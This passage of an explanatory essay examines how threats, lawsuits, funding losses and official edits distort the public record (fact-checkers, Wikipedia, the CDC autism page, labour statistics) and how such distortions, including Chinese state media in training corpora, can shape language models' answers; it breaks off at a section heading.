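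It is less clear whether the economists changed their topics. About half of the estimated fall came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, but that half was not statistically significant on its own. The researchers could separate topic from vocabulary for the environment, because most papers on the subject had never used the flagged terms. At the more dependent universities, the flagged words became less common but the share of papers about the environment barely changed, so those economists may have kept the topic and changed their wording.

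Academics also put pressure on one another. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in which 9% to 25% of academics supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings. Right-leaning academics censored themselves more than left-leaning ones. The federal word lists mostly discourage terms that are more common on the left, so the two pressures together can keep more research out of the record than either would alone. For example, one economist might drop a paper on racial discrimination while another drops a paper that colleagues would consider offensive.

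### Security researchers

Security researchers look for flaws in software and investigate the criminals who exploit them, so they can attract threats from both companies and gangs. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 of these researchers and 22 journalists who cover the same field. They advertised it on their own websites and social media, and people who had received threats may have been more likely to respond. Even so, 23% of respondents said they had never received one.

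About half of the respondents reported legal threats, and 39 of the 112 had received threats from criminals. After a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work, so as many as 37% may have done so. In some cases the employer made the decision because it did not want to risk a lawsuit. Others gave in because they had no lawyer or employer to support them.

Criminal threats were less effective than legal ones, at least against researchers. Of the researchers who received a criminal threat, 85% changed nothing. Journalists seemed more likely to give way, but there were too few of them to be sure. One reason people resisted may be that many of the criminal threats were not believable, whereas someone who sends a lawyer's letter is plainly able to sue. Of the 25 people who received threats of violence against themselves or their families, only six considered them credible.

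Besides causing retractions, threats can affect work before it is published. In the survey, 44% of respondents said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting, including some who had never been threatened. One journalist had avoided writing about certain groups for fear of retaliation, and one researcher's organisation for a while had a policy against mentioning a particular gang in public. The survey doesn't show how many findings went unpublished as a result.

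### Abuse over COVID-19 and climate change

Scientists who study COVID-19 and the climate have received a lot of abuse, but surveys tend to measure their distress and withdrawal from public life rather than changes in published findings. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. It found that 15% had received death threats and 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence. Those who were attacked most often were the most likely to say that this had affected their willingness to speak to the media. In a 2023 survey of 468 climate scientists by the campaign group Global Witness, 39% reported online abuse related to their work.

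A virologist who stops giving interviews may still publish the same papers, but in newspapers and on social media, someone who knows less about viruses may answer reporters' questions instead. An AI system that learns from both the papers and the coverage could encounter sound research alongside worse public discussion of it. To show that abuse had changed the research itself, a survey would need to ask about abandoned studies and altered conclusions, much as Kempner asked about research topics.

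### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Someone above an institution's experts can also replace its text, even if the experts haven't changed their minds or censored themselves. A single employee can do something similar without permission, as happened with the edited map of the war in Ukraine.

On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed a web page which had stated that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. The new version stated that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", as CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reported the next day. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, had ordered the change. Nobody had asked the CDC's own group on developmental disabilities for its view,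 according to a KFF Health News article reprinted by POZ.

The health department told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link between vaccines and autism. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it added that existing research had "not definitively ruled out potential associations". Alison Singer, the president of the Autism Science Foundation, replied that no study can show that one thing does not cause another, and that a large body of research had found no link.

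Her first point is that no study can rule out every possible increase in risk. A very large study might show that a vaccine raises the rate of autism by no more than 1%, but ruling out an increase of 0.1% would take a larger one. If the CDC required studies to rule out every increase, it could not describe anything as harmless. According to Gounder, in *The CDC Nominee Who Hasn’t Read the CDC Website*, more than 40 studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people, have found no link between vaccines and autism. Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of one by August 2026, as Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*. The CDC had changed its summary of the evidence, but nobody had shown that the underlying data had changed.

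The revised page also contradicted itself. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. According to KFF Health News, the CDC explained in a note that the heading remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who had cast a decisive committee vote for Kennedy's confirmation. A program that took its facts from the heading would record the opposite of one that used the text below. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration still said on other pages that there was no link, according to HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage*.

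In July 2026 the CDC replaced the note while seeking Cassidy's support for Erica Schwartz, the nominee to lead the agency. The new note says that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reported that the rest of the page, including the disputed sentence, stayed the same. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* found that the page also still cited a retracted study linking vaccines and autism. Cassidy called the update a sign of good faith but said the page was still wrong and would frighten some parents.

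He had reason to worry about readers. CIDRAP News' *Words matter* describes a study in *Science* which found that the revised message could discourage people from vaccinating. There seems to be no published test of whether chatbots' answers changed too. Researchers could run one by asking a chatbot about vaccines and autism several times, giving it the old page, the new page or neither. They would also need to test it with ordinary web search, because a chatbot that finds the CDC's page may also find the other government pages and the many articles criticising the change.

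Outsiders can detect this kind of replacement more easily than self-censorship, because they can compare the page with its earlier version. Scientists who knew the evidence objected within a day.

### The dismissal of the labour statistics chief

On 1 August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the agency published weak employment figures. It estimated that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump said the numbers had been rigged to make Republicans look bad, but offered no evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. Former officials pointed out that the agency's head does not calculate the figures.

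The agency surveys employers every month and updates its first estimate twice as late replies arrive, so revisions can be large without anyone rigging the numbers. The revisions that August were unusually large, and critics could reasonably ask whether too few employers were replying on time. That would be a reason to improve the survey, but it would not be evidence that someone had falsified it.

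The dismissal was a clear case of coercion, but there is no good evidence that it changed the data. The agency's next report, in September, was also bad news for the president. It estimated that the economy had added only 22,000 jobs in August and had lost jobs in June, which suggests that the staff had not started adjusting the figures to please Trump. They may still become more cautious in ways that are harder to see, such as delaying a change of method that would make the economy look worse.

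Honest revisions also make tampering harder to recognise. The agency first estimated that the economy had added 147,000 jobs in June 2025, then cut that estimate to 14,000 in August and to a loss of 13,000 in September. Someone who found the three figures in a collection of web pages, without their dates or an explanation of how the survey works, might well suspect tampering.

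## Pressure on fact-checkers and Wikipedia editors

Fact-checkers and Wikipedia editors mostly work from what others have published, deciding what to believe and how to summarise it. Any gaps that pressure has left in newspapers or official records therefore carry over into what they write. They also face direct pressure from politicians, courts and angry strangers, and many fact-checkers depend on a single funder.

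### How a fact-check is made

Suppose the owner of the paper mill writes on Facebook that the burst tank injured nobody. A fact-checker first decides whether to check the post. It has to make a factual claim rather than express an opinion, and it should be spreading widely enough, or matter enough, to be worth the time. Next, the fact-checker gathers evidence, for example by asking the owner how he knows and asking the hospital how many workers it admitted. The fact-checker finally publishes the evidence with a verdict, such as "false" or "missing context". Outlets that work with Facebook's owner, Meta, can also attach a rating to the post, and Meta may then show it to fewer people.

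Pressure over which claims to check is the hardest kind to see. No outlet can check everything, so readers won't notice if the mill's lawyers frighten it into picking a different claim. The mill can also pressure the hospital to withhold its admissions list, and an honest fact-checker who cannot get the list may have to call the claim unproven.

Pressure to change a verdict is easier to detect. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, outlets that sign the network's code must document their sources so that others can repeat the check. If a check lists eleven injured workers but its verdict is "missing context", a reader can tell that something is wrong.

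### Threats, lawsuits and money

The network belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American journalism non-profit. In February 2026 it surveyed its members about the previous year, and 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5% of the membership, answered.

| Share of organisations that | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faced harassment or threats | 78% | 65% |
| Faced legal action over their journalism | 16.4% | 20.4% |
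| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Checked claims about elections and politics | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Checked claims about public health | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| Checked claims about climate science | 75.2% | 55.5% |
| Checked historical claims | 59.9% | 40.1% |

In a question that was new for 2025, 29.2% also reported pressure, restrictions or interference from a government.

Harassment became less common overall, though 24.1% of organisations said they had experienced more of it than the year before. Harassment had forced 17.1% to change how they worked, for example by altering bylines, pausing coverage or adding security, according to their responses. Of these changes, only pausing coverage directly keeps facts out of the record, and the survey does not give the number of organisations that did so. The rise in legal action amounts to about five organisations, so a small change in who answered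 could have produced it. Organisations that closed during the year are also likely to be missing from the survey.

In the survey, 89.1% of fact-checkers named funding as one of their biggest challenges, while 19% named harassment or safety. About 67% called their finances vulnerable, which could mean relying on one funder or having too little in reserve, and another 9% said they were in crisis.

Much of fact-checkers' income had come from Meta, which paid outlets to check posts on its platforms. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and let users write corrections instead, as X does with Community Notes. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, Meta provided an average of 34.3% of fact-checkers' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024.

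The size of that fall is uncertain. The 2025 averages for the different revenue sources add up to about 128%, so they cannot all cover the same group of organisations. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) describes the earlier figure as an average among outlets that took part in Meta's programme, whereas the network presents the later one as an average across all respondents. Including outlets that received nothing from Meta would lower the average even if Meta had not cut its spending.

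A company that ends funding for its own reasons is not applying pressure as defined here, because it is not trying to change what anyone publishes. But dependence on one funder can influence what an outlet publishes even without a threat, just as newspapers were less critical of carmakers that advertised with them. In the survey, 56.9% of organisations got at least half of their revenue from a single source.

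*Harassment of Fact-checking Media Outlets in Europe* (Cvjetićanin, 2023) surveyed 41 fact-checking outlets in 28 countries and found that 90% had experienced harassment from politicians or other public figures. Nine of the 11 individuals singled out by attackers were women. At some outlets, staff had quit because of the abuse.

Of the 35 outlets that answered a question about lawsuits, 14 had faced at least one, and one outlet had faced more than a dozen. Most of the 38 cases on which the survey collected information were still pending. The outlets had lost only one, in which the court objected to misleading wording but did not dispute the fact-check's accuracy. Even so, the cost of defending a lawsuit can deter a small outlet, and about half of the outlets surveyed had ten employees or fewer.

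A Bosnian politician filed a criminal complaint accusing Faktograf, the Croatian fact-checking outlet that published the survey, and two other outlets of censoring free speech. About half of the survey's respondents were in Southern Europe, where attacks by politicians were more common, so the results probably overstate how often politicians attack fact-checkers across Europe.

### Fewer fact-checks, different topics or different verdicts

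Pressure could lead fact-checkers to publish less, choose other topics or reach different verdicts. There is some evidence on the first two.

The number of fact-checking projects has begun to fall. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. Ryan also found a 6% drop in articles tagged with ClaimReview, which identifies fact-checks to search engines, from about 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 to about 38,000 in the same months of 2025.

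An outlet can stop using the tag or label and still publish fact-checks. The Dispatch, a conservative American site, has hardly updated its fact-check section since October 2025, but its editor told Ryan that it had published fact-checks within other articles. A dataset made only from labelled fact-checks would leave those out.

Most of the closures Ryan explains involved money or staffing. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after its writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. Threats had a clearer effect in the Republic of the Congo, where Rosie Pioth, the founder of Fact-Check Congo, fled the country after reporting on the 1982 bombing of Brazzaville's airport.

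Fewer organisations covered each subject in the network's survey, with the steepest falls in climate science and historical claims. The survey recorded only whether an outlet had checked any claims on a subject, so an outlet that went from a hundred climate checks to one would show no change. Over the same year, the share of outlets that mostly checked political claims rose from 11% to 19%, while the share that mostly checked non-political falsehoods online fell from 31.4% to 24.1%. The loss of money from Meta might explain part of this, because Meta was paying for checks of social media posts.

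The International Fact-Checking Network says it is unclear whether outlets covered fewer subjects because they had fewer resources or because they chose to specialise. Harassment fell in the same year, so it is a less likely cause of the overall decline, but it could still have influenced which subjects outlets dropped.

None of these surveys or counts measured whether pressure changed verdicts. A simple tally of verdicts would not settle the question, because it also depends on which claims are checked. Suppose an outlet checks 60 claims by politicians and finds half of them false, then checks 40 viral posts and finds 90% of them false. Overall, 66% of its verdicts are "false". If the outlet then loses its funding from Meta and checks only ten viral posts, with everything else unchanged, 39 of its 70 verdicts are "false", or 56%. It appears more lenient even though it judges claims by the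 same standard.

A better study would take claims that several outlets had checked and compare the verdicts of outlets that came under pressure with those of outlets that did not, before and after the pressure began. It would still miss claims that outlets avoided checking out of fear.

In 2019, a complaint from four Republican senators led Facebook to remove a fact-checker's rating from a post, according to Cvjetićanin. An American activist had claimed that abortion is never medically necessary, and Health Feedback had rated the claim inaccurate. Health Feedback did not change its verdict and kept the article on its website, where the European survey still linked to it in 2023. A developer who collected Facebook's labels after the removal would have missed this verdict, even though it was still available on Health Feedback's website.

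### The charge that fact-checkers were already biased

Critics say fact-checkers were biased long before anyone pressured them. In the abortion case, critics accused Health Feedback of relying on biased sources. Thirty of the European outlets said people had accused them of censorship, stifling free speech, or both. If the critics are right, some pressure may have improved the record, for example by making an outlet more careful about calling its opponents' claims false.

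Cvjetićanin replies to the charge of censorship that fact-checkers in Meta's programme can rate posts but cannot remove them. This is a fair answer, although a rating can still lead Meta to show a post to fewer people. Cvjetićanin also says that courts have almost always sided with the fact-checkers, but this is based on very few cases, with four decided and another five dropped or dismissed.

The rule that outlets must publish their evidence is a stronger reply, because critics can use that evidence to show exactly where a verdict went wrong. The rule does less to answer complaints about which claims an outlet chooses to check. An outlet could check 50 false statements by one party and five by another, get all 55 verdicts right, and still mislead readers about which party makes more false statements. It is also possible that the first party really does make more. Finding out would require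 checking a random sample of both parties' statements, and fact-checkers do not choose claims at random.

An outlet can be biased and also change its work under pressure. The comparison of verdicts described above could still measure the pressure's effect if the outlet's bias stayed about the same over the period.

### How a Wikipedia article is settled

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. Suppose a volunteer writes in an article about the mill that the accident sent eleven workers to hospital, and cites the regional newspaper. Another editor deletes the sentence, and the first restores it. If they keep reversing each other, an administrator can restrict editing of the article while they argue on its discussion page about whether the newspaper is reliable and how much space the accident deserves. The Arbitration Committee, a group of volunteers, handles serious disputes over editors'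 conduct and can ban people.

Wikipedia editors are not supposed to win arguments by bringing in supporters. In a July 2026 Techdirt essay, long-time editor Britta Gustafson defends Wikipedia's ban on its co-founder, Larry Sanger, who had tried to recruit his followers to help change the rules on how articles represent different viewpoints.

Pressure can affect a Wikipedia article without reaching its editors. If a newspaper withdraws a story under pressure, a sentence in the article may lose its only source, and the editors may have to remove it. Pressure can also drive away the person who would have restored the sentence, or make the site's host take the article down.

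Wikipedia normally keeps every earlier version of an article, so readers can see what editors deleted and when, but not what they were too afraid to add. This record still makes Wikipedia easier to study than a newspaper, whose discarded drafts are private.

### Abusive comments and editors who leave

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023), used this public history to study what happens after someone abuses an editor. They collected 57 million comments from the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors in the six most active language editions. They counted a comment as toxic if software estimated that about eight in ten people would call it toxic.

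They then counted the days on which each editor made at least one edit, in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after. Editors might become less active over time anyway, so the researchers compared them with similarly active editors who had received a comment that was not toxic. The estimated effect is

Δ = (after − before, toxic comment) − (after − before, other comment)

Suppose editors who received a toxic comment went from 10 active days to 8.5, while the comparison group went from 10 to 9.7. The first group lost 1.5 days and the second lost 0.3, so the toxic comment is associated with a loss of 1.2 days.

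Those counts are invented, but 1.2 days is the study's estimate for the English edition. Estimates for the other languages range from 0.34 days in Italian to 1.85 in French, which the paper summarises as 0.5 to 2 days. Smirnov and colleagues warn against ranking the languages, because the software may score toxicity differently in each.

These losses are small compared with the work that goes into Wikipedia. The paper's total for the English edition is 265 years of lost activity from comments made over two decades, or less than one day for each of the edition's more than 120,000 active editors.

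The effect on newcomers may be more important, because some who leave after a toxic comment might otherwise have edited for years. On English Wikipedia, 47% of editors leave after a single contribution, regardless of the comments they receive. Those who received a toxic comment after their first or second contribution were 1.8 times less likely to continue than other newcomers.

The comparison group makes it unlikely that editors were just losing interest or reacting to comments in general. The drop was also larger after more severe abuse, as we would expect if the abuse caused it. But the two groups may have differed in ways other than the comment. Smirnov and colleagues point out that an abusive message may be part of a wider dispute, which could itself have made the editor give up. Some of the recipients may also have been vandals whom other editors insulted and administrators then blocked,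 and losing them would improve the encyclopedia.

Survey evidence also suggests that abuse itself drives some people away. The paper cites a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia contributors in which 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they had stopped altogether. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these percentages may not apply to editors in general.

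### When China blocked Wikipedia

Pressure on one group of editors can also lead others to contribute less. When the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia, people in mainland China could no longer easily edit the Chinese-language edition, but people elsewhere could. This created a natural experiment, because the reasons for the block were unrelated to the contributors who could still edit. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that contributors who were not blocked reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average.

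Nobody had threatened these editors or cut off their access. Zhang and Zhu conclude that the editors contributed less because part of the reward is social, and they now had fewer people to share the work with. Another possibility is that they had less to do, because the missing editors were no longer adding text for others to correct or dispute. Either way, counting only the lost work of editors whom a government has blocked would underestimate how much writing the encyclopedia lost.

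If, for example, mainland editors had made 300 of every 1,000 edits and other editors had then made 42.8% fewer, the total would have fallen to about 400. People who could still edit would have accounted for about half of the 600 lost edits.

The study measured the quantity of contributions, not their content. Such a block probably also changes the content, because people in mainland China are likely to know more about events there and may view them differently. The remaining editors could write accurate articles that leave out much of what the blocked editors knew.

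### The ANI lawsuit in India

Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, sued the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, in July 2024. ANI asked for about $240,000 because Wikipedia's article on the agency reported accusations that it had served as a propaganda tool for India's government. The article cited several news organisations for the accusations, but ANI's complaint did not name any of them as defendants.

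The Delhi High Court ordered the foundation to identify three editors who had worked on the article, so that ANI could pursue them individually. When the foundation missed the deadline, the judge warned that the court could have Wikipedia blocked in India. Under an arrangement reached that November, the foundation forwarded the court papers to the editors and gave their email identities to the judge under seal, which kept those identities from ANI, at least temporarily.

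By then, editors had also written an article about the lawsuit, which mentioned criticism of the judge's order. The High Court ordered the article's removal, and on 21 October 2024 the foundation hid the page from readers and editors. India's Supreme Court overturned the takedown order on 9 May 2025 and called it "disproportionate", as JURIST's *India Supreme Court reverses takedown order against Wikimedia on free speech grounds* (2025) reported. A program that copied Wikipedia during those six and a half months would have missed the article.

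In a separate order in April 2025, the High Court told the foundation to remove the statements that ANI considered defamatory. The Supreme Court set the order aside that month, according to Maktoob Media's *Supreme Court sets aside Delhi HC order*, though ANI was free to apply again.

ANI's lawsuit against the Wikimedia Foundation is unresolved. *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Wikimedia Foundation Inc & Ors* (2026), a Delhi High Court order of 28 March, records that the two sides had finished their written pleadings. The foundation and another defendant had applied to have the suit rejected without a trial. The next hearing is due on 27 January 2027.

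In early 2025, cybercrime police in the Indian state of Maharashtra also opened a case against four Wikipedia editors for not removing "objectionable" content about Sambhaji, according to Inc42's *Delhi HC Directs Wikipedia To Take Down Defamatory Content Against ANI*. Many people in the state revere Sambhaji, a 17th-century ruler.

These cases show that courts and police can reach individual volunteers, but not how other volunteers responded. Researchers could find out by comparing how often people edited articles about Indian politics before and after the court ordered that the three editors be identified, using articles about another country's politics as a control. They could also check whether editors deleted critical sentences more often after the order.

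### Attempts to identify editors in the United States

American law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users write, so people who object to a Wikipedia article have more reason to pursue its editors. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, prepared a presentation on how to expose editors it believed were "abusing their position", according to Techdirt's *Heritage Foundation Presentation Details Plans To Doxx And Target Wikipeda Editors* (2025). The presentation is evidence that there was a plan, but it doesn't show whether anyone carried it out.

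The US House Oversight Committee (2025) then sent the Wikimedia Foundation a letter requesting identifying details, such as names, IP addresses and activity logs, for editors who had been the subject of Arbitration Committee action since January 2023, with a deadline of 10 September 2025. According to the committee's *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025), the aim was to investigate organised efforts to influence American opinion in breach of Wikipedia's rules.

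Common Dreams' *GOP Investigation Pressures Wikipedia to Reveal Identities of Editors* describes the targets as editors who had portrayed Israel negatively, and links the request for their names to the Heritage plan. The letter does express concern about bias against Israel, but its request covers only editors whom the Arbitration Committee had acted against, and it includes those disciplined over subjects unrelated to Israel.

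The House committee had a legitimate subject to investigate. Its letter cites research on pro-Russian attempts to manipulate Wikipedia and the sources that AI chatbots learn from, and such manipulation makes articles worse. But an account's edits are already public, so investigators could look for coordinated editing without knowing anyone's name. Identifying editors might show whether a foreign government was behind an account, though it could also let an honest editor's employer, or someone who had threatened that editor, find out what the editor had written.

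The letter was a request rather than a subpoena, and it is unclear whether the foundation provided any names. The criticism that prompted it continues. One of the reports the letter cites was written by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a group that campaigns against antisemitism. *Damage Done*, the ADL's follow-up a year after that report, argued that bias still shapes Wikipedia and that the work of banned editors remains on the site without review. If that is right, banning editors does not remove their errors, and somebody else has to find and correct them.

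### Whether fewer editors means less accurate articles

The studies of abuse and of the Chinese block measured how much people edited, not how accurate the articles were. Smirnov and colleagues cite earlier research in which articles with more conflict on their discussion pages tended to be of lower quality. Conflict may drive away good editors, but poor articles may also lead to more arguments.

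A simple calculation suggests where a loss of editors would do the most harm. Suppose an article contains an error, and each person who watches the article has a 10% chance of correcting it in any given month. With n people watching, the average number of months until someone corrects it is

Months = 1 / (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| People watching the article | Average months until someone corrects the error |
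|---|---|
| 30 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0 | Never |

If a third of the 30 editors watching an article leave, an error in it lasts about three days longer. If one of the three editors watching an obscure article leaves, an error lasts about a month and a half longer, and if all three leave, it stays indefinitely. This fits the experience of Gustafson, who writes in Techdirt that many of the most popular articles are very informative, but less prominent ones do not consistently get enough attention.

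The calculation assumes that everyone who watches an article is trying to improve it. Accuracy might rise if the people who left were vandals or paid by the mill. The calculation also assumes that editors leave at random, but pressure may drive out some more than others. If lawsuits mostly frighten editors who add criticism of powerful companies, people who remove such criticism will meet less resistance, and the articles will lean in the companies' favour. Abuse could have a similar effect on other subjects. Smirnov and colleagues cite a survey in which women who had experienced abuse were more likely to stop contributing, and Wikipedia already has too few biographies of women.

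Researchers could test the effect on accuracy directly. They could match articles whose main editors left after abuse with similar articles whose editors stayed, then ask specialists to look for errors without telling them which articles were which. The specialists would also have to list important missing facts, because an article that nobody maintains can become misleading even if every sentence was true when it was written.

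## How a distorted record reaches a language model

An error in an obscure Wikipedia article can last for years if nobody is watching the page. Whether it changes an AI system's answers depends largely on how many other pages cover the same point. One altered page among billions may have no effect in training, but a chatbot that looks something up may read only two or three pages, so an error in one of them can change its answer.

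The best evidence that a distorted record affects language models comes from state media. Researchers have found Chinese state media in training corpora and shown that training on such text can change a model's answers. The evidence on threats to individual reporters is much less direct.

### How often a fact appears

Each time a model predicts the next piece of its training text, a small adjustment makes the real continuation more likely. If many pages report that the mill accident put eleven workers in hospital, many small adjustments make "eleven" more likely.

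*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) measured how repeating a fact in the training text affects whether a model learns it. The researchers used invented facts, which the models could not have learned elsewhere, and tested recall with multiple-choice questions. The models were small, with 360 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each doubling of the number of times a fact appeared raised accuracy by about the same amount. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar pattern for real facts in the open model OLMo, which was more likely to recall a fact the more often it appeared in the corpus, in English and in other languages.

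This pattern means that removing pages does more damage to a fact with few sources than to a famous one. Suppose each doubling of the number of pages adds five percentage points to the chance that a model answers correctly. If five pages report the mill accident and the owner gets four of them taken down, the chance falls by 11.6 points. If 1,000 pages report a famous accident and four are taken down, it falls by 0.03 points, about 400 times less.

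The rarest facts probably don't follow this rule, because models barely learn them. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gave existing models further training on documents about particular people, places and other entities. The models learned little or nothing about entities that had rarely appeared in their original training, and what they did learn soon faded. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, likewise reports that learning a rare fact often takes disproportionately more data.

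Pressure probably does the most damage to a model's memory of moderately obscure facts, which appear on enough pages for the model to learn but come from few enough sources for someone to intimidate. If a model wouldn't have learned a casualty figure from five pages, removing four of them doesn't affect its memory. But a chatbot has to look up facts this obscure, and its answer then depends heavily on the one page that remains.

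Pages that stay online longer can also appear more often in training data. FineWeb, a training corpus made from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, but only 58 million after removing duplicates, so the average article appeared about twice. A story that a newspaper withdraws after a week may miss every crawl, while a press release that the mill leaves online for ten years can enter the corpus many times.

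### When pages contradict one another

Pressure can also put false statements into a corpus alongside true ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

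Krestnikov then compared the probability that a model gave to the correct solution with the total for all the wrong ones that the same method could have produced:

Share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors, so training had filtered out some of them. It scored 48.8% against a consistent false rule, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, so training had filtered out none of those errors. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results. In one exception, a different kind of false rule did less well against the correct answer, and Krestnikov could not fully explain why.

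The model favoured consistent errors more often when they were more common. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the model favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when it produced 80%, the model did so in 90%. If four of the five pages about the mill change "eleven" to "four", the false figure also appears on 80% of them, whereas four altered pages out of 1,000 would be only 0.4%.

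Independent honest mistakes are often like the random errors, while a false figure that several newspapers print to please the same advertiser is more like the false rule. The comparison is loose, because a casualty figure does not follow a rule that a model can learn from other examples. But Krestnikov got a similar result with real text by consistently swapping names in Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for example, every "France" became "Japan". The models were all small, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial ones.

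### Filters and the mix of sources

Some developers screen their training text for state propaganda as well as for quality. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, do this with Russian-language data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on certain subjects, so most Russian pages on those subjects give the state's view whether or not Russians agree with it. Removing these pages makes the corpus less one-sided, but it cannot add the pages that people were afraid to write.

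The need for such filters depends heavily on the language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. State media also supply 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, but all of those pages come from editorially independent broadcasters, so a large share does not always indicate government control.

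Within the small English share, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Controlled outlets' pages more than doubled around 2016. Then, from late 2024, pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, which the researchers attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. These percentages are based on each outlet's 2025 rating, applied to every year, and the 2025 ratings newly classed Voice of America and other US government broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

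### Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in *Nature*, is the most thorough attempt to trace government-controlled news into commercial models. The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political ideas.

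The researchers searched for text from state-coordinated articles among 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of those articles. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched. The rate was higher for pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword.

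State-coordinated text had about 41 times as many matches as there were pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison overstates the gap, because the matches include copied passages on any website, while the Wikipedia figure counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers looked for copied wording from both, state-coordinated text matched 12 times as many pages as Wikipedia did.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would keep most of the copied text. Many matches involve only part of a page or standard official phrases. But when two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off for a match, they judged at least 85.6% of them to involve copying.

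To find out whether commercial models had trained on Chinese state-coordinated media, the researchers gave each model the first half of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that media. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The models had therefore probably seen the state text in training, but the test does not show whether that text affects their other answers.

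### Training a model on scripted news

To see whether the text changes answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave copies of it further training on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- unscripted articles, also from state-controlled media, on similar topics and of similar date and length
- general web pages from CulturaX of similar length, without any documents from the other two sets

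The researchers asked each version of the model 144 questions about China, in Chinese. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the model without the extra training. If the training made no difference, this would be the case about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

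The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the differences could be:

| Extra training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| 64,000 general web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted news articles | No, its system is a hybrid |
| 64,000 scripted news articles | No, it is a democracy |

The scripted news articles had a larger effect than the unscripted ones. Both sets are Chinese reporting on similar events from state-controlled media, so the Chinese language alone cannot explain the difference.

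The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. Text added late in training tends to influence a model more, and in the experiment the state media came after almost everything else. The researchers acknowledge this in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article about their work. A commercial developer would normally mix state media articles with trillions of words from other sources.

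### Asking the same question in two languages

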